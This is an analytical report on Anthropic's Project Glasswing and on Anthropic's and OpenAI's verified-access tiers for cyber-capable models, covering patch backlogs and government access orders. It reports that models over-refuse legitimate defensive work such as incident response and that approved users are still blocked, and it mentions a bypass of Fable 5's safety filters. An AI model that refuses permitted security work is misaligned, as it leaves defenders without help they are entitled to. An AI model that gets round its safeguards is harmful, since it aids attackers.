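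Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 per cent. The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked, using the model's own severity rating, so they are not simply a subset of the 1,094 in the table.

Most of the delay at that point came before any maintainer was involved. Nobody had checked 4,450 of the 6,202 flaws, and Anthropic was still preparing to report another 827 that it counted as confirmed. Comparing the 75 patches with the 6,202 findings, or with all 23,019, would therefore blame maintainers for not fixing flaws that nobody had told them about.

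Some of the repaired flaws were serious. In wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a genuine website, so an attacker could have set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the carefully developed system that Ozment and Schechter studied, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it.

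### How the ratio had moved by November

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings. The latest figures, which Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November, cover flaws of every severity. They can be compared with the dashboard's first version, which also covered every severity and is recorded in Openwall (2026), but not with the 75 patches out of 530.

| Open-source findings of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
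|---|---:|---:|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports with a known patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 23 weeks, reports increased by about 150 a week and patches by about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived. They may never need to patch every reported flaw, since many are minor and some reports are probably wrong. Still, the maintainers look much like the overloaded team in the queue models.

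Maintainers also became less likely to reply. They had acknowledged 91 per cent of reports in May and 71 per cent by November. The May and November figures are not perfectly comparable, because the latter include flaws found by other Claude models, and Anthropic had stopped counting many reports that turned out to be duplicates.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower patch count of 217, only 15 more than in early September, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats it. VulnCheck took the figure from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings. Anthropic reveals which flaw an entry refers to only after a period of secrecy, so the ledger probably leaves out many flaws that maintainers have already patched. The dashboard's 629 is the better estimate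 of patches, although it depends on Anthropic's own counting.

VulnCheck also noticed that the ledger's duplicates had jumped from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase does not support VulnCheck's inference that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The duplicates do suggest that the headline total is too high, since they made up more than a fifth of the 7,349 ledger entries and nobody has reviewed most of the 37,966 suspected flaws.

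### Companies repairing their own code

Repairs went much faster where the people who found the flaws also controlled the code. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla has paid staff to maintain it, so the speed of repairs probably depends more on staffing than on whether the code is public.

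Other companies reported similar changes. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

Some companies made rapid progress without a restricted model. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the tool also describes how to reproduce each flaw and drafts instructions for a patch. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not say how serious these were or how many companies took part, so we can't calculate a rate. But the figure does show that companies could find and repair many flaws with a model anyone could buy.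 For those flaws, the companies needed time and staff more than early access to Mythos.

By October the partners' totals were far larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scanning had added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of them were of high or critical severity. The count came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Anthropic did not give a matching total for patches.

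Outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the programme, according to *Glasswing* (2026) from the German site KIberblick, because a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own software never appears on Anthropic's dashboard. The partners' private repairs could therefore be the largest benefit of the head start, but there is the least public evidence for them.

### Why volunteers fall behind

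A company that scans its own code can hand a flaw to the programmer who wrote the faulty part, but an open-source project gets the report from a stranger. Someone on the project, often a volunteer, then has to reproduce the flaw, decide whether it matters and design a patch that doesn't break other software, while keeping the flaw secret until users can update.

Before Glasswing began, maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and the lead developer of cURL, the data-transfer tool, said that its security reports had doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic's reports were better than most, but they still added to maintainers' work. Several maintainers told the company that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to slow down to give them time to design patches.

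Anthropic said in May that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. This is almost certainly too low for the whole group, because the average leaves out the 455 of 530 flaws that were still open.

Other maintainers wanted all the reports at once. As of May, Anthropic had sent out 1,129 of the 1,596 reports without an outside check, which it said the maintainers had requested. In October it turned this into a regular service called OSS Scanner, which sends the model's reports directly to projects that sign up and leaves the checking to them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company did this because it had managed to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and says the service is for those that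 can keep up with reports of serious flaws.

cURL signed up and received 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email on 5 November. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what happened to them:

| The maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security importance | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

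The last report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality overall, because 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, but too long and "way too eager" to call those problems vulnerabilities. Some suggested patches were almost right, but more often somebody had to work out the fix by hand. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

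Anthropic's published accuracy rate of 94 per cent and cURL's confirmation rate of 11 per cent measure different things. The outside firms count a finding as correct if the flaw is real, even if the maintainers already know about it or will never fix it. cURL's maintainers judged whether each flaw was a security threat, and they had recently raised their standard for what counts as one. The batch was also unusually minor. Anthropic rated 44 of the 45 flaws low-severity, so the batch doesn't show how accurate the model is about serious flaws.

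The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source projects, had a better experience as a Glasswing participant. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans with Mythos 5 that started from each project's threat model, a statement of which attacks the software is meant to withstand. This filtered out findings the project would have dismissed. False positives were rare, and each finding came with a draft patch that had gone through a separate review. Preparing reports this way is more work for the sender but much less for the maintainer.

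Anthropic has since put more money into repair through a $35 million fund for organisations that patch open-source software or automate the work, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The fund pays in credits for Claude, which recipients can use to draft more patches, but it doesn't pay maintainers for the time they spend reviewing them.

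### Schneier's objections

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who co-wrote the rediscovery study *Taking Stock*, has been among Glasswing's best-known critics. Six days after its launch, he called it "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. He reported that the security company Aisle had replicated Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. After the May update, Schneier (2026) went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found it weird that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, suspected "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details.

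Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of patches. Like much of the industry, it has a policy of keeping a flaw secret for up to 90 days while maintainers work on it, and many reports were only weeks old. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. The maintainers were also overloaded.

The first reason was fair in May but no longer applies, because the 90 days for every flaw reported by 22 May ended in August. Even if all 629 patches on the November dashboard were for those early reports, they would cover only 39 per cent of the 1,596. Some of the remaining reports were probably false or duplicates, and Anthropic may still be missing some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But maintainers' lack of time now looks like the main explanation, and it doesn't require anything to be wrong with the data.

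Schneier is right that outsiders had to take a lot on trust. Anthropic's ledger helps a little. For each flaw that is still secret, the company publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that will let outsiders check later whether the description has been changed. For now, they can't use the hash to judge whether the flaw is important.

The independent tests of Mythos Preview mostly measure how well it attacks, whereas Schneier's complaint was about finding flaws. He had already accepted in April that the new models were more sophisticated attackers. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, called it a "significant step up over all existing models" on its test of attacks against websites. Mythos Preview also came first on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests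 of exploit writing that Anthropic had helped to support.

Mozilla's tenfold increase is more relevant, because it comes from one organisation searching one product with an older and a newer model. It isn't a controlled test, since Mozilla may also have searched harder or become better at using the models. Aisle's replication of Anthropic's discoveries doesn't show that an older model would have made them, because a flaw is much easier to find for someone who knows roughly where it is. Schneier said that data was missing and, as one of his readers commented, without it he couldn't rule out that Mythos was better.

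Part of Schneier's argument supports the head start. If older models can find many of the same flaws, attackers can find them too, and defenders have more reason to hurry. If Mythos Preview's real advantage is writing exploits, then withholding the model kept that ability from attackers while the partners could use it to prove which flaws were dangerous.

### No comparison group

Measuring what early access achieved would require knowing what the partners would have done without it. Microsoft and Google were already searching their own software, and strong public models such as Opus 4.7 were commercially available. Members also received free credits, shared tools and considerable attention from their own managers, any of which could have led to more repairs.

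When about 150 organisations joined Project Glasswing in June, roughly two months after the first 50, Anthropic could have made a rough comparison of how many serious flaws each group had fixed in April and May. Anthropic chose the first members for the importance of their software, so the groups differed, but it could have used records from before April to adjust for some of that difference. No such comparison is public, and outsiders would struggle to make one because Anthropic's announcements did not name most of the members.

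Epoch AI found a sharp rise in severe vulnerabilities published by 21 major organisations, including several Glasswing partners. It thinks easier discovery almost certainly accounts for some of the increase, but it doesn't credit Glasswing in particular. A count of published flaws can't separate the effect of early access from the effects of everything else that changed in 2026.

There is even less evidence of prevented attacks. Anthropic gives one example, in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account. The benefit came from detecting fraud, not from fixing software flaws before attackers found them.

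VulnCheck counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, found that attackers had exploited only two, and concludes that the danger was exaggerated. The number would be the same if the programme had worked, because attackers should rarely exploit flaws that defenders find and patch first. If attackers learned of the two exploited flaws from the patches or advisories, those cases are examples of the harm from disclosure that Rescorla described in 2004. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to catch attackers trying to exploit flaws that Glasswing had already fixed, and show that the attackers had found those flaws independently.

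## Verified access and the argument over who should get it

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were also running verified-access programmes that any security professional could apply to join. Both companies give these programmes as their main answer to complaints about over-refusal. The programmes have started a second dispute, about who should qualify and who should decide.

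### Differential access

The idea behind these programmes, differential access, is older than Glasswing. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 policy paper, defines it as shaping who can use AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. The paper argues that developers usually decide how widely to release a capability based on how criminals could misuse it, and seldom check which defenders could use it safely. It proposes three approaches to differential access.

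| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities, such as those that open-weight models already match | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Vetted users, in tiers |
| Deny by default | The highest risks, such as giving a small gang the abilities of a state | A few selected defenders under close monitoring |

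Defenders have priority in all three approaches. Promoting access means releasing a model and helping defenders adopt it through subsidies or early access. Even a developer that denies access by default should look for defenders who can use the model, or build a weaker tool from it for other defenders. In one of the paper's examples, a government keeps a powerful system to itself but uses it to test other organisations' defences.

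A developer choosing an approach starts with what the model can do. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests using a scale from AISI that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model is rated by its highest score in any area, so one that scores 2 at one kind of work and 5 at another is treated as a 5. The developer then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software, and looks for defenders who could help achieve it. It assesses their maturity (whether they can use the model securely) and their criticality (how much other people depend on them). Defenders have to be more mature to get access to a more capable model.

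A developer can give users different levels of access to the same model. If the model is fairly risky, the developer might give managed access to software suppliers and security companies while small businesses get only the guarded version. Anthropic does something similar by offering Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted users.

Counting only the highest score is cautious but crude, because open-weight models may catch up at attacking networks long before they catch up at writing browser exploits, and a developer that followed the rule strictly would keep restricting both. However, the paper lets developers lower a model's effective level with safeguards, which could mean blocking only the tasks on which the model is still ahead of open-weight models.

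### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to have a single access tier, which covered Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models. In June, Mythos 5 was available only to selected Glasswing partners, but an independent researcher with a paid subscription can now apply to use a successor to it.

Anthropic sets these conditions:

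| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, and checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, and developing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | Organisations whose testers do mainly offensive work | Organisations that test critical systems |
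| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security conditions | Multi-factor login, and API keys replaced at least every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, network controls and background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |

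From 15 December, the defence tier also requires phishing-resistant login and bans long-lived API keys. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the specialised tier.

Red-team applicants need evidence of their work. An established testing firm can show a recent credit for a published vulnerability or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's own red team has to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An identity document can't establish that a test is authorised, so this confirmation helps, but Anthropic still has to trust the company to follow its own procedure.

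Anthropic normally keeps records of what participants do so it can look for misuse. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep the exemption for internal work, so techtipsy's complaint that applicants must give up such exemptions doesn't apply to everyone.

Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service, and the clients may not prompt the model themselves. Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

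Approved users can also be blocked from doing permitted work. Anthropic warns that refusals and classifier blocks may continue while it improves its safeguards. Verified access therefore reduces over-refusal but does not end it, and Anthropic has not published how often approved users are still blocked.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and for developing or validating exploits. The tier also determines which models a user gets, according to OpenAI:

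| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

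An incident responder with Blue access must therefore choose between OpenAI's strongest model with standard safeguards and a weaker model that refuses less. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users. When Astra came out in September, OpenAI blocked its more advanced functions, such as writing exploits, even for Daybreak members, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Red users have since gained access to those functions.

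Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for logging in. Red is for organisations and requires stronger verification, although a few individuals have it as an exception. Neither tier exempts users from data retention by default. OpenAI gives no target time for deciding on applications.

Blue makes almost no difference to the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of requests for advanced work, such as linking several exploits or bypassing a login.

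| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused 98 per cent of these requests because of its training. OpenAI had to train a different model to let vetted users do this work. The test left out the routine tasks that Blue is for, such as reading logs or analysing malware, so it does not show that Blue is useless to defenders. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for those tasks, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

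A model that rarely refuses could also attack systems its user never meant to target. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help keep an honest tester's agent off another company's server, but it is less help against a dishonest tester, who can declare that server to be in scope.

Some safeguards apply even in Red. After approval, an administrator still has to enable the reduced refusals, and in OpenAI's coding app the user also has to turn them on, so a fully approved analyst may be refused because a setting is off.

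### The June 2026 order

Governments can also decide who gets a model, as the US government did in June. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

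Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile users could get past the models' safeguards. Its concern followed the Amazon report of a way around Fable 5's filters, which had produced one working demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order did not keep anything in the report from attackers, though the government may have worried about what else a bypass could let them do.

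The reason also doesn't fit Mythos 5 well, because the bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic relied instead on selecting who could use it. Withdrawing it mainly affected the defenders Anthropic had chosen.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, including more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. It lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

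Under the order, all security teams using Fable 5 and all Glasswing partners with Mythos 5 lost access to those models. Anthropic's announcement did not name the partners. Foreign partners waited longest to regain access because the 26 June approval covered only American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating the foreign partners' access on 30 June, and announced on 1 July that access to both models had been restored.

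Nobody has published an estimate of the harm to defenders. The harm was probably limited, because defenders had used the models for only three days and the order did not cover older models such as Opus 4.8. A similar order today could do more harm, since many more defenders now rely on Mythos models.

### Small and foreign defenders

Strict entry rules favour organisations that already have good security. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that tiered access could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. It points to water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities, which attackers often target and which may struggle to afford even basic protection. A small clinic may not have staff to apply for access or run the model.

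The usual reply is that such organisations benefit indirectly through their suppliers' patches. The clinic can also hire a security company that has access. Axios reports that OpenAI lets companies including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its cyber models into their products and services. Anthropic has expanded access to Mythos 5's capabilities through similar partnerships, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

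In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders of essential services in the United States and abroad. The training may matter as much as the subsidy, since many defenders lack the expertise to use a model they can already get. It's too early to tell how much of the money will reach small organisations.

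These replies don't help the independent researcher. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers exploit development. Anthropic's defence tier covers validating vulnerabilities, but a researcher checking whether a flaw is real may soon need to write an exploit to prove it. PHP's developers made their repair a priority only after they received a working exploit. If Calif had been one person with a defence-tier account, the model might have refused to write that exploit.

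*Asymmetry by Design* proposed more access for such people. Its sample tiers would let vetted security researchers develop exploits that demonstrate a flaw, but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. The companies may have good reason to be stricter now that models are far more capable than in 2025. But they could make an exception for researchers with a public record of responsibly reporting flaws, since Anthropic already accepts that kind of evidence from testing firms.

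Washington has the power to shut off American models, and subsidies can't protect foreign defenders from that. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", Sobhan reports, and argued that the European Union needed AI of its own. Anthropic wants to serve defenders abroad, as Glasswing's foreign members show, but it may be unable to continue if ordered to stop. Identity checks might make a future ban easier to apply to foreigners alone, because many identity documents show nationality. A foreign hospital that depends on an American model should probably keep an open-weight one ready, as Hugging Face advises for other reasons.

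### Who decides who may defend themselves

OpenAI made this objection itself when it expanded its programme in April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI proposed clear criteria, such as identity checks, and planned to automate more of the decisions. It aimed to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, whereas Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

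The two companies have since moved closer together. Anthropic now takes applications from individuals and publishes a description of the evidence it wants. OpenAI reserves its strongest cyber model for organisations it approves separately. One of OpenAI's criteria, the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, leaves plenty of room for judgement. A large security company can easily argue that it meets this standard, while a school that only wants to protect its own network may find it harder.

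Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, but the rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company. This matters more as the models improve, because a security firm that loses access could lose customers to competitors that still have it.

The companies can respond that they are responsible for what their models do and may have to act within minutes when an account looks stolen. That is a good reason to let them suspend access quickly, but a weaker one for giving them the final decision, since an outside body could review the suspension afterwards. Publishing rejection rates would also help, because outsiders currently can't tell whether small or foreign applicants are rejected more often.

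### Vetting during an emergency

A victim of an attack may need a decision on access within hours. Anthropic's defence tier covers incident response and malware analysis, the kind of work that models refused to do at Hugging Face, so the company's two-week target for red teams mostly doesn't apply to victims. The target for the defence tier is two days, which is much faster than the several days that earlier applicants describe.

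Anthropic's two-day target for approval would still have been too slow for Hugging Face. GLM-5.2 did the analysis in hours. If the company had applied under the present rules when the attack ended on 13 July, and Anthropic had met its target, approval would have come on 15 July, a day before Hugging Face published its first disclosure. Customers who use Claude through some cloud providers could wait even longer, because access to Mythos starts about five business days after approval.

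Applying for verified access before an incident answers most of the objection for a company with a security team. It helps less for a small business that has never thought about incident response. That business would probably hire a specialist firm anyway, so it could rely on the firm's access, provided the firm's approval covers work for clients.

A company that has prepared can still lose access through a small mistake. On Anthropic's developer platform, a company that exceeds the user limit for the red-team or specialised tier loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra people. An administrator who rushes to add colleagues during an attack could lock everyone out. Approved users can still be blocked, so even a well-prepared team needs a fallback.

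Neither company's published rules include a fast track for organisations under attack. A fast track would be risky because criminals would claim to be victims. A developer could reduce the risk by requiring a known incident response firm to vouch for the applicant and by giving temporary access only for analysing existing code and logs, which is most of what Hugging Face needed.

### When access leaks

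Each approved user gives attackers another way to gain access. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that defenders with access to the most powerful models will become valuable targets, and Anthropic has already caught several groups using stolen API keys for its ordinary models.

Suppose, using an invented figure, that each approved organisation has a 1 per cent chance each year of letting somebody steal its access, independently of the others. With n organisations, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

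1 − 0.99^n

This puts the chance of a leak at about 40 per cent for 50 organisations, 87 per cent for 200 and almost 100 per cent for 1,000. Letting in more small defenders therefore makes a leak more likely, especially if their security is weaker than average. A developer with thousands of approved users should assume that thieves will sometimes get in, and limit what they can do before somebody notices.

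Many of the conditions of verified access are designed to limit the misuse of stolen access. A key that expires within a week is less useful to a thief than one that lasts for months. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one key for about three weeks. Under the present defence-tier rules, that key would have expired well before the three weeks were up, although an intruder still inside the victim's network might have stolen its replacement. Physical security keys make it harder to trick a user into handing over a login. Data retention lets the developer look for attacks after they have begun, but it also creates records of a company's weaknesses that the developer has to protect.

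Verified access controls can't prevent misuse by an approved employee with a real identity and a company device. Background checks and user limits reduce the risk. Past some point, further checks would exclude many honest defenders for each dishonest one they caught, but nobody has published the figures needed to locate that point.

A leak also does less permanent damage when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can cancel a stolen login. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

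### If attackers can download something as good

Some critics think vetting is pointless because attackers can use open-weight models. They are right about tasks those models already do well, such as analysing ordinary malware.

*Asymmetry by Design* accepts this and suggests that once open-weight models match a capability, developers may prefer to promote access to it, with some monitoring for misuse. Restrictions would then be temporary and should be eased as open-weight models improve. Since those models lag by roughly four to seven months, a developer could review each restricted task every few months and open the ones that open-weight models can now do as well.

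OpenAI's tiers already work somewhat like this, since Blue users get fewer refusals on several older models but not on the newest ones. But OpenAI hasn't said that it compares its models with open-weight ones, and it may refuse less on the older models simply because it has had more time to test them.

For the most advanced work, the objection is premature, because open-weight models have not yet caught up with OpenAI's newest.

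### Wider release, longer delay or government control

Supporters of wider release include Ng and, among the large developers, OpenAI, at least in what it said in April. They argue that defenders are so numerous and varied that a company choosing a few dozen will miss many who maintain important software. Withholding a model could even give well-resourced attackers better access than the excluded defenders have, which Commey calls access inversion. *Asymmetry by Design* adds that there will be an "offensive overhang" if defenders go without the latest capabilities while states or private projects advance quickly, because the defenders will be badly prepared when someone steals or misuses a model.

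"Wider release" can mean several things, however. A company that gives verified users more help, as OpenAI did in April, can still monitor them and cancel their access, which it cannot do once it has released a model's parameters. Someone could consistently support the first kind of release and oppose the second, and the case for letting more defenders use a hosted model is much stronger than the case for publishing its parameters.

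Others want models withheld longer. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release widely. Axios reports that OpenAI delayed Astra in August after safety tests found critical hacking abilities. Bove, citing Politico, writes that the Trump administration asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and Sobhan reports that it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

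Glasswing found flaws much faster than volunteers could patch them, and both supporters and opponents of a longer delay can cite this. Supporters can say that the repairs are unfinished, while opponents can say that a longer delay won't produce more volunteers and will stop helping once open-weight models catch up.

A third group would give the government a larger role. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, according to Sobhan. An executive order in June set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to offer the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Anthropic supports government testing before release and wants legally binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

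Governments have some advantages over companies. They know about undisclosed threats, they can pay to protect hospitals that no supplier would find profitable to serve, and voters can hold them accountable. Anthropic involves the US government when it vets people who test power grids and similar systems, where a mistake could affect millions of people.

The drawbacks became clear in June, when the government acted on a report about one bypass, gave Anthropic no time to separate foreign users from American ones, and cut off the defenders it presumably wanted to protect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of the limits on GPT-5.6, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". A published procedure with a notice period and an exemption for vetted defenders would have avoided much of the disruption. Anthropic has asked for a "durable, transparent process" of this kind, though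 it would also benefit commercially.

Even a well-run review takes time away from defenders. If a 30-day preview delayed their access while open-weight developers kept to their own schedule, it would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead, or a seventh of a seven-month one. The government could avoid most of that loss by testing the model while the first defenders were using it. But if the tests found a serious problem, it would again have to decide whether to take the model away from them.
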